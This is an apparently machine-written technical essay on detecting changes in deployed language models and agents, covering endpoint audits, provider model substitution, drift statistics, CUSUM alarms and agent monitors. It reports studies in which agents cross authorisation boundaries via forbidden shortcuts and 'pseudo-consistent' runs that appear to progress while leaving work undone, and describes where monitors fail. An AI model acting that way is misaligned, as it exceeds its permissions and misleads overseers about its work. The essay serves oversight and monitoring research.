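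The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June. Testing it only on primes had therefore made a change in its usual guess look like a loss of ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability, which is what a model can do, and behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and the study had shown a change in behaviour.

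They also criticised the programming test, which counted code as a failure unless it ran exactly as returned. The June version often added text around the code, which made even correct code fail.

The accuracy figures above come from a revised version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have gone slightly too far in calling all the models equally bad. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on the revised test, well below the 84.0% that GPT-4 scored in March. The two findings probably differ because Chen and colleagues included composites with a factor below 30, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out, and the March version could recognise easy cases such as even numbers.

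Their main point still holds, since the June version may have been able to solve the same problems with a different prompt. But as they point out, this is little help to a company whose product relied on the old behaviour. A two-sample test would have detected the change in guesses straight away, but someone would have had to try other prompts to find out whether the model had lost the skill.

The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled by date, so it didn't show that the company had changed a model in secret. A test for secret changes would have to monitor an endpoint that is supposed to stay the same or compare it with a trusted copy.

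### Auditing commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues had a trusted copy because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. In the summer of 2024, they compared answers from 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, with answers from the published weights. They asked every endpoint to continue Wikipedia passages, and also gave coding problems and general instructions to those serving the smaller models. They accepted an endpoint if it matched the weights at either full or 16-bit precision.

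They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's. One of these differed from the real Llama-3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Testing an endpoint on one type of prompt cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the work before publication.

A flagged endpoint doesn't necessarily give worse answers. On the coding problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. A flag also doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting.

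Customers of closed models don't have the weights, so they have to compare an endpoint's answers with its past answers or with those of the same model on another cloud.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers providers that deliberately substitute a cheaper model. Asking the model its name is unreliable because the provider can add a hidden instruction to give a different one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, which is a reason to keep probes private and make them look like ordinary requests.

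Substitution is harder to detect if the provider replaces the model for only some requests. If a share $q$ goes to the substitute, the MMD between the mixed answers and the real model's is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{mixed}} = q^2 \times \mathrm{MMD}_{\text{full}},$$

where $\mathrm{MMD}_{\text{full}}$ is the value if the substitute answered everything. Replacing 10% of requests thus leaves only 1% of the full MMD. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) includes mixed routing in its tests of 16 models from 10 families, and tries to estimate the share of substituted requests as well as which model replaced the original.

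The risk seems greatest with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It audited three and found that their behaviour often differed from that of the official APIs. Some endpoints showed signs of serving a different model from the one claimed.

Continuous monitoring has to be cheap. One project ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a cheaper method that needs only text. The method searches for "border inputs", short prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make one token appear every time.

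To find border inputs, the researchers send random short prompts three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later collect three answers to each and compare the mix of tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt will match a quarter of the time by chance, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. (With hourly checks, that is still eight or nine times a year.)

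On altered versions of nine open models, this method achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The string-kernel test at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tried. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the result provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

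Both teams also monitored real endpoints. The log-probability study followed 189 endpoints, most for only part of its monitoring period, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so nobody has confirmed the changes. One suspected change was probably a different encoding of the same tokens.

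The border-input study found 8 lasting changes across 53 endpoints over 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who kept using the old name and didn't read the changelog would have been switched to the new model without knowing it.

### Faults that took weeks to find

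Providers can also change a model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's reports on its 2025 serving faults and 2026 Claude Code problems give unusually precise dates for such changes.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler bug affecting choice of tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10–18 |
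| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning lost after an idle hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The wrong-server fault lasted longer for some customers, since the fix did not fully reach Amazon's cloud until 18 September.

The compiler bug shows how hard such faults can be to reproduce. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software must compare token probabilities across many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could produce different answers for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround, which happened to hide a second bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. In August 2025, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround,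 which exposed the second bug. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial trials of new versions on small groups missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result can still be right. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Symptoms also differed between platforms. At its peak, the wrong-server fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but 0.18% on Amazon's.

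A customer would also have had trouble detecting the wrong-server fault with a two-sample test. At the initial rate of 0.8%, the fault would have affected about two of 250 probe answers. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the MMD would have been only about 2.6% ($0.16^2$) of what it would have been if every request had. A simple check would have worked better for the stray characters, since Thai script in an English answer is easy to search for. Anthropic has since added such a check and plans to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

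A test of the API would have missed the faults of 2026 because they were in the product around the model. A company should therefore run some probes through the same harness its agents use, as well as directly on the model.

Anthropic's own tests also missed these faults at first. Two unrelated experiments made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing the word limits showed no decline. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after complaints led it to remove prompt lines one at a time and use a broader set of evaluations. It now plans to run similarly broad evaluations for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

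### What providers expose and what monitoring costs

Customers learn about most changes from model names, changelogs and status pages, all of which depend on the provider noticing and reporting the change. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September 2025 that it had found the causes of faults in its models' output (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full explanation five days later, six weeks after the first fault began.

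API access varies widely between providers and can become more restricted. As of March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log-probabilities per token and Google's Vertex AI returned five, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock returned none. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens per request for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. This makes one-token tests on OpenRouter more expensive. Tests that use border inputs don't need log-probabilities, but they failed on two Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, and with it the first token the model wrote.

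Suppose the company with 500 agents uses 12 endpoints. Hourly checks with border inputs would cost about $26 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Finding out whether each change matters is more expensive. At the log-probability study's rate of 0.86 alarms per endpoint per year, the company would get about ten alarms a year. Running 200 agent tasks five times after each alarm, at $0.50 per run, would cost about $5,000 a year, plus the time of whoever reads the results. It makes sense to use the cheap test to trigger the larger one, because the cheap test can react to changes that have no effect on refunds or invoices.

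Using different tests for different providers also makes comparisons unfair. If one provider returns log-probabilities and another doesn't, the company can detect much smaller changes in the first provider's models. That provider may then seem less stable only because it reveals more data. To compare providers, the company should run the same text-based test on all of them and use log-probabilities only as an extra warning. Even then, the same test can detect changes well in one model and hardly at all in another.

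None of these tests shows what an agent will do differently over a 20-step task, either. For that, the company has to measure the agent's actions, including its choice of tools. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same MMD statistic to tool choice.

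## Measuring change in what an agent does

To find out whether an agent has changed, a company has to turn the agent's traces into numbers and compare them with the baseline. The numbers can describe which tools the agent called, the order and arguments of the calls, what the agent wrote, or how the task ended. Each measure uses only part of the trace, so it can stay steady while the rest changes a great deal.

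### How often the agent calls each tool

Suppose a refund agent has three tools, which look up orders, read the returns policy and issue refunds. In the baseline period, they accounted for 60%, 30% and 10% of its calls. This week the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. The agent used to make six lookups for every refund and now makes fewer than two, so someone should probably check its work.

Let $p_i$ be tool $i$'s share of calls in the baseline, $q_i$ its share now, and $n$ the number of calls now. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, giving more weight to tools that were rare in the baseline:

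$$\chi^2 = n\sum_i \frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

For 200 calls, this is 200 × (0.0225/0.6 + 0 + 0.0225/0.1) = 52.5. For 20 calls with the same shares, it is 5.25.

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people applying for loans have changed:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example, lookups contribute 0.043 and refunds 0.137, so the PSI is about 0.18 however many calls there are. A common rule of thumb from lending treats values below 0.1 as a small change and above 0.25 as a large one, but its cut-offs may not suit agents.

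The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i+q_i)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two periods have no tool in common. In this example it is 0.03. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.18 here and easy to confuse with the PSI.

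These measures handle new tools badly. If the agent never called a tool in the baseline, $p_i$ is zero, and both chi-squared and the PSI require division by zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which one they pick. If the new tool now accounts for 1% of calls, replacing zero with 0.001 adds 0.02 to the PSI, while replacing it with 0.000001 adds 0.09. The JSD can be calculated with zeros, but the new tool adds only 0.005 to it, even if the agent is using that tool to delete customer records. A separate rule that reports the first use of any tool is safer.

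Tool shares also change with the workload, so the company should compare tasks of the same type or reweight them first. Even then, the shares don't show the order of the calls or the size of the refunds.

### Size of a change and strength of evidence

The PSI and the JSD measure how large a change is. Chi-squared also depends on the amount of data, because its formula multiplies by $n$. After 20 calls, chi-squared is 5.25, and an unchanged agent would produce a value at least that high about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). After 200 calls, it is 52.5, and an unchanged agent would produce a value at least that high less than once in a billion times. The company therefore has weak evidence of a change after 20 calls and very good evidence after 200, although the shares moved by the same amount.

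A company that looks only at the PSI will raise many false alarms about agents that make few calls. With three tools, random variation alone gives an unchanged agent an average PSI of roughly 0.1 over 20 calls and 0.01 over 200, so a PSI of 0.18 is unremarkable after 20 calls. The p-value for 20 calls is also only approximate. The chi-squared approximation works poorly when the baseline predicts just two refunds, so an exact test would be better.

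Relying only on chi-squared can flag changes that are too small to matter when an agent makes many calls. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls and its shares move from 60/30/10 to 59/30/11. Chi-squared is about 117, so the change is almost certainly real, but the PSI is only 0.001 and the change may not need any action. It makes sense to require both a minimum size of change and reasonably strong evidence before raising an alarm.

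The figure of 52.5 also depends on the company knowing the baseline shares exactly. If it estimated them from only 200 earlier calls, it should compare the two samples, which gives a chi-squared of 17.1. With 20 calls in each period, the result is 1.7 (p ≈ 0.42), which is little evidence of a change.

Another assumption is that the calls are independent, but an agent that makes 20 calls per task produces 200 calls from ten tasks. One complicated dispute could account for many of the lookups. If calls in the same task had a correlation of 0.5, 20 of them would contain about as much information as two independent calls, and 52.5 would shrink to about 5. The company can avoid this mistake with a permutation test that shuffles whole tasks, rather than single calls, between the two periods.

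### The order and arguments of calls

Suppose the refund agent normally looks up the order, reads the policy and then issues the refund. If it starts issuing the refund before the other two steps, each tool's share of calls stays the same. To detect the change, the company needs to measure the sequence of calls.

The usual choice is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the distance between the first $i$ calls of sequence $a$ and the first $j$ calls of sequence $b$. Starting from $d_{i,0}=i$ and $d_{0,j}=j$, a program fills in the rest with

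$$d_{i,j} = \min\{d_{i-1,j}+1,\; d_{i,j-1}+1,\; d_{i-1,j-1}+\mathbf{1}[a_i\neq b_j]\}.$$

Moving the refund to the front takes one deletion and one insertion, so the distance is 2. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives 0.67.

Edit distance weights every edit equally, so reading the policy before looking up the order also gives a distance of 2, even though that change is probably harmless. If the company cares about a specific sequence of steps, it can measure that directly, for example as the share of refunds that came after a lookup.

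Edit distance also grows when tasks get longer. A disputed claim with ten calls is at least six edits away from a simple return with four, even if the agent handles both correctly. Since an unchanged agent doesn't always make the same calls, the company should compare the average distance between old and new runs with the average distance among the old runs.

An agent can also call the right tools in the right order with the wrong arguments, such as a refund of £400 instead of £40. One measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

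$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are now the old and new shares of each argument value. (The PSI is the sum of this divergence and the one with $p$ and $q$ swapped.) It works for arguments with a few possible values, such as a reason code. For amounts of money, someone has to choose bands, and the result depends on the choice. For order numbers it is useless, because almost every value is new.

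*DriftGuard* measures changes in single actions. It restores the agent to the same point twice, once with its memory unchanged and once with the harmful part of one stored entry removed, and compares the agent's next decisions. It records separately whether the agent chose a different tool, gave different arguments, or changed the execution (the required calls, their order or the target of the output). The preprint deliberately does not combine these results into one weighted number. A company could run the same comparison on its probe set when it moves to a new model, to check whether the new version picks a different tool or sends the same refund to a different account.

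### What the agent writes

To compare texts by meaning, software can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A company can send the same question to an agent every week and track how similar the answers are. A drop in similarity shows that the wording or topic has changed. But "your refund was approved" and "your refund was declined" share a topic and most of their words, so they can score as very similar despite meaning the opposite.

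*Nautilus Compass* uses cosine similarity to compare each prompt with short "anchor" texts that describe good or bad conduct. It takes the three closest anchors of each kind and calculates

$$\text{drift score} = S_{\text{good}} - S_{\text{bad}},$$

where $S_{\text{good}}$ and $S_{\text{bad}}$ are weighted average similarities. A prompt with averages of 0.45 and 0.50 scores −0.05, which is under the alert threshold of −0.032. The system scores what the user writes, before the agent has replied. It can therefore warn that a request resembles ones that led to trouble in the past, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

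The wording of the anchors mattered more than the choice of embedding model. The AUC on the 100 hand-written test prompts was 0.51, no better than guessing, when the anchors were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness". It rose to 0.79 after the developer rewrote the anchors as first-person descriptions of a task, and then to 0.84 with a multilingual embedding model. A simple keyword search scored 0.62.

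The highest figure, 0.92, came after the developer studied the prompts the system had misclassified and added ten similar examples to the bad anchors. The preprint acknowledges that this makes 0.92 an unreliable guide to new prompts. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, labelled by a language model, but the section on that test defers the results. Real sessions also contained harness notifications that looked like user prompts, and the developer estimates that filtering them out removed 80% of false alerts.

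The experiment with six models from five vendors (two were Google's) tested whether an alert improves conduct. Over 120 pairs of answers, the average conduct score was 0.830 without the alert and 0.840 with it, a difference within the noise. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871 (p ≈ 0.03), but the experiment tested four kinds of conduct, and this result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for refusing destructive commands fell by 0.145, though on only 20 prompts, possibly because the alert quotes the bad anchor, which can show the model the destructive command again.

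Measures of text are also poor at detecting false statements, because a sentence with a wrong figure looks much like one with the right figure. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that combine simple text embeddings with records of each step, such as its tool, its duration and any error. On 604 runs from a safety benchmark made by another group, the main monitor flagged 51% of runs in which the agent took actions with excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

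### Errors, denials and overrides

Outcomes are closer to what the company cares about. It can count failed tool calls, actions that the permission system denied, and decisions that staff overrode. To compare a rate $r_1$ from $n_1$ baseline tasks with a rate $r_2$ from $n_2$ current tasks, it can calculate

$$z = \frac{r_2-r_1}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $r$ is the rate for both periods together. Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance. If overrides of the invoice agent rise from 2% to 4% between two weeks of 1,400 invoices each, $z$ is 3.1. With 200 invoices a week, it is only 1.2. Serious failures are rarer still, so outcomes often provide little evidence until a lot of harm has already happened.

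The counts also depend on people and rules outside the agent. Denials go up if the company tightens permissions, even if the agent keeps making the same requests. Overrides go down if reviewers get tired and approve everything. If staff review only 140 of the 1,400 invoices, the override rate should be calculated from those 140. Switching from random checks to checks of the largest invoices will also change the rate, even if the agent behaves the same way. Errors can fall because an agent has stopped attempting difficult tasks.

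When a program can check an agent's work directly, it may detect failures more accurately than any statistical measure. Dubey's program used the tool results the agent had received to recalculate the total it reported, and checked whether the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54%, with a 17% false alarm rate. Direct checking suits refunds and invoices, but it can't check whether an agent gave a customer sensible advice.

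Evaluators can also count how often an agent exceeds its authorisation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* measured this in 25,207 runs with 13 models. It used 648 tasks in simulated workplaces, and each task had a permitted way to finish and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent might need to draft an email using one contact record but also have access to a manager's mailbox. A run counted as a violation if the tool name and arguments of any call matched a list of forbidden calls. A language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

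| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Llama-4-Maverick had the fewest violations, but it finished only about a quarter of the tasks. An agent that does very little has few chances to do something forbidden. Similarly, when the researchers made Qwen3.6-35B plan its work before acting, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of violation-free runs that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. A company that tracks violations should also track completed work.

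The shortcuts were usually avoidable, since at least one run completed the task without a violation in 86% of the tasks analysed. The violation rates were also stable, with a standard deviation below two percentage points for every model when the researchers repeated the benchmark four times. A company could therefore use tasks like these as probes and look for changes in the rate, but it would need many of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over all 648 tasks, which implies roughly 6 points for a set of 20.

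These rates come from a benchmark that the study describes as a stress test, and they don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The benchmark's designers tried each task eight times in total across two models and kept it only if at least two attempts crossed a boundary. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B, had the highest violation rate of the 13 models, which may partly reflect this selection. The detection rule also misses violations that aren't on the list. A person checked 20 tasks and found the permitted path feasible in only 70% of them.

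### The Agent Stability Index

The Agent Stability Index combines many of these measures into one number. *Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposed it for systems in which several agents work together. The index has 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; edit distance between chains of reasoning; gap between predicted and actual accuracy |
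| Tool usage | 0.25 | Chi-squared for tool shares; edit distance between call sequences; KL divergence of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Share of decisions on which agents agree; messages per handover; how consistently each agent handles its own types of task |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new types of error; share of interactions that people correct |

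If $R$, $T$, $C$ and $B$ are the average values of the measures in each group, the index is

$$\mathrm{ASI} = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.$$

A program calculates the stability score over windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Like a trust score, it is a weighted sum, but it is meant to measure only stability.

Each measure must be converted to a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, before the measures can be averaged. Rath doesn't give a formula for this step, and the choice can determine whether there is an alarm. Two possible formulas are $1/(1+\chi^2)$, which converts the refund agent's chi-squared of 52.5 from 200 calls to 0.02, and $1-\chi^2/n$, which converts it to 0.74. If the other 11 measures are all 0.80, the index is 0.735 with the first formula and 0.795 with the second, so only the first is below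 the threshold. The first formula would also make an agent with more calls look less stable than one with fewer calls and the same change in its tool shares.

The weights also mean that only the response consistency group can trigger an alarm alone. If an agent's use of tools changed so completely that all three tool measures fell to 0, while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, but the alarm triggers only below 0.75. If people had to correct every interaction and nothing else changed, the index would still be 0.93. A company that used the index would need separate alarms for individual measures, especially for human corrections.

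Some measures may be impossible to calculate for a given agent. Many of the refund agents work alone, so the coordination measures, which carry a quarter of the weight, don't apply to them. Some providers hide their models' reasoning, so the company can't compare those models' chains of reasoning. If the company drops these measures for some agents and keeps them for others, the agents' indexes measure different things.

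The evidence for the index comes entirely from simulation. Rath simulated 847 workflows by modelling how GPT-4 and Claude 3 agents might behave, and also generated the labels for correct answers. The paper's best-known result, a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, compares simulated systems with an index above 0.85 to those with an index below 0.70. It provides no evidence that real agents decline by this much, or at all. The reported p-values below 0.001 are not evidence of this either, because simulating more workflows can make a p-value smaller.

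Human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task in the systems with a low index, but this result is also partly circular because the rate of human intervention is one of the index's 12 measures. The paper's list of limitations describes financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could easily mislead someone who skipped the methods section. The index is more useful as a list of things to measure than as a tested detector.

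### Moving a monitor to new models and tasks

Experiments with real models suggest that monitors often fail when applied in a new setting. Dubey collected 2,823 agent runs, mostly from small open models, and fitted monitors to healthy runs to flag anything unusual. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B and applied to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, had an AUC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUC to 0.885. This is a strong reason for a company with several providers to calibrate monitors separately for each model.

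Recalibration doesn't solve every detection problem. Most failures in Dubey's experiments were faults inserted by the researcher, and the detection rate depended on the type. The main monitor caught 48% to 100% of endless loops across nine sets of runs, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. Companies most need to catch failures that occur naturally. Among these, monitors without recalibration ranked runs no better than chance, though there were few such failures to test.

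Changing the tasks can disrupt a detector as much as changing the model. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), detectors trained to identify agents under an attacker's control did about as well as guessing on a different benchmark. A separate monitor did not fail in this way, contrary to a preregistered prediction, but its alarm settings did not carry over from one benchmark to the other.

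He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested whether four existing monitors, none designed for the purpose, could detect agents that gradually leave the task the user authorised through steps that each look reasonable. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 248 runs based on desktop, finance and clinical benchmarks. Of these, 80 were ordinary, 81 drifted from the task at a known step, and 87 were "pseudo-consistent", meaning the agent seemed to make progress while leaving work undone, relying on weak evidence or carrying on after it had finished.

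AgentSpec enforces written rules. R-Judge uses a language model to judge whether the latest step is safe, given either that step alone or that step and the two before it. AgentAuditor uses a language model to judge whether the whole record is safe. MAS-Shield generates rules for the task and checks each step against them. He et al. compared these monitors with their own, RGE, which uses a language model to describe each step and then applies fixed rules to calculate how far the run has moved from the agent's permitted role, goal and evidence.

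The table gives averages over three benchmarks and, where relevant, three language models. F1 combines missed and false alarms in one figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases.

| Monitor | F1, drifting runs | F1, pseudo-consistent runs | Ordinary runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
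| AgentSpec | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge, one step | 28.6% | 1.2% | 99.1% |
| R-Judge, three steps | 32.3% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | 29.5% | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| MAS-Shield | 66.0% | 67.9% | 3.4% |
| RGE | 86.2% | 34.3% | 99.1% |

MAS-Shield raised an alarm on nearly every ordinary run and did no better than a monitor that flagged everything, even though it seems to come second on drifting runs. Such a monitor would score about 67% on drifting runs and 68% on pseudo-consistent ones. Giving a language model more of the record didn't help much. AgentAuditor was given the whole run and did about as well as R-Judge, which was given a single step.

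The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older monitors. AgentSpec had only three default rules, against deleting files, sending data out and opening system files, and the researchers deliberately left out openly malicious commands, so its score of zero was almost guaranteed. Nobody tuned the other monitors for the new task, and the researchers designed the drifting runs around the same three ideas (role, goal and evidence) that RGE measures. The results are good evidence that a monitor's default settings can fail on a new problem, but weaker evidence that RGE would do as well on drift someone else designed.

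RGE was weak at detecting pseudo-consistent runs in finance and clinical work. With GPT-4o as its language model, it caught only 2 of 56 on those two benchmarks, compared with 30 of 31 on the desktop benchmark. A desktop setting visibly changes when the agent finishes, but in a financial analysis an unnecessary extra check looks much like a careful one. He and colleagues argue that adjusting the threshold cannot supply the missing information.

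Running such a monitor across a whole fleet would also be expensive. RGE used about 4,000 tokens or more per step, so monitoring two million steps a day would require at least 8 billion tokens. In the experiment, 0.9% of ordinary runs triggered an alarm. At that rate, 100,000 ordinary runs a day would produce about 900 false alarms, which would take staff 75 hours to review at five minutes each.

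## Setting alarms over time and across a fleet

A statistical test's false alarm rate applies to one test of one agent. If the company with 500 agents tests each of them daily at a 5% false alarm rate and no agent has changed, it should expect 25 false alarms a day (500 × 0.05).

False alarms also accumulate when a single agent is tested repeatedly. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent tests is $1-0.95^n$. With one test a day, that is 40% after ten days, 79% after 30 and 99% after 90. A stricter test delays the first false alarm but does not prevent it.

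Many teams test far more often than once a day. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examines how to monitor a grader model, a language model that judges another model's output. According to Li, teams usually check a grader by running a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window after every new observation. This method raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams where nothing had changed.

### Three windows in a row

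A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several bad results in a row. The Agent Stability Index, for example, has to stay below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions to trigger an alarm. If an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a low score in each window, and the windows are independent, the chance of three low scores in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Rolling windows give much less protection. If each window starts one interaction after the last, neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 interactions, so one odd customer can lower all three scores. For a score that behaves like an average, the chance of three low windows in a row is about 3.6%, only slightly below 5%.

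The company should therefore count only windows that don't overlap, though it then has to wait for 150 interactions. Even separate windows aren't fully independent, because an unrepresentative baseline affects all of them.

### Cumulative sums

Factories have dealt with this problem for decades, and Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends similar methods for language models. The monitor updates a statistic after each observation and raises an alarm when the statistic first passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes.

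The best-known method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. To detect a fall, let $z_t$ be the number of standard errors by which day $t$'s result is below the baseline. The chart starts at $S_0=0$ and follows the rule

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

with an alarm when $S_t > h$. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the size of the shift the company wants to detect.

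The invoice agent handles about 200 invoices a day and normally opens the contract for 90% of them, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Suppose the share is 88%, 86% and 87% on three days in a row. None of these is unusual alone, but with $k=0.5$ the sum rises to 0.44, 1.83 and 2.74. A day at 92% would then lower it to 1.30.

The average run length is the average time until an alarm. For independent, normally distributed results, a standard approximation is

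$$\mathrm{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b}+2\Delta b-1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta=\delta-k, \quad b=h+1.166,$$

where $\delta$ is the true shift in standard errors. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the average time to a false alarm, and $\delta=1$ gives the average delay in detecting a fall of one standard error. The table uses $k=0.5$.

| Threshold $h$ | Time to a false alarm, one agent | False alarms across 500 agents | Delay for a fall of one standard error |
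|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 days | 1.5 a day | 8 days |
| 5 | 938 days | 1 every 2 days | 10 days |
| 8 | 19,100 days | 1 every 38 days | 16 days |

Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and delays detection by only six days. An alarm that triggers when a single day is three standard errors below the baseline takes 44 days on average to detect the same fall, and it raises false alarms more often than a CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5.

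CUSUM charts also suit slow drift. If the invoice agent's share falls by half a point a week, the trend alone pushes the sum past 5 on day 32, when the share is only 2.3 points lower. This works only with a fixed baseline. If the baseline were a rolling average of the previous 28 days, the gap between it and the current share would stay just under the allowance, so an alarm would depend on random variation.

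The calculation also assumes that the baseline is accurate. A baseline averaged from 28 daily results is typically off by about 0.19 standard errors. If it is 0.2 standard errors too high, the average time to a false alarm drops from 938 days to about 200.

How a company sets its threshold can cause even more false alarms. One method splits the baseline data in half and sets the threshold by how much the halves differ. But a small live sample varies more than a large half of the baseline, so the threshold can be too strict. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated this method in *Recursive Governance*, and it flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier. The problem disappeared when they calibrated the threshold with the same calculation that the live monitor used.

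### Tests that allow continuous checking

Some tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the company checks. They work like a series of bets. Suppose the company starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the invoice agent now skips the contract more often than its usual 10% of the time. After $n$ invoices, its wealth is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda(x_i-0.1)\bigr),$$

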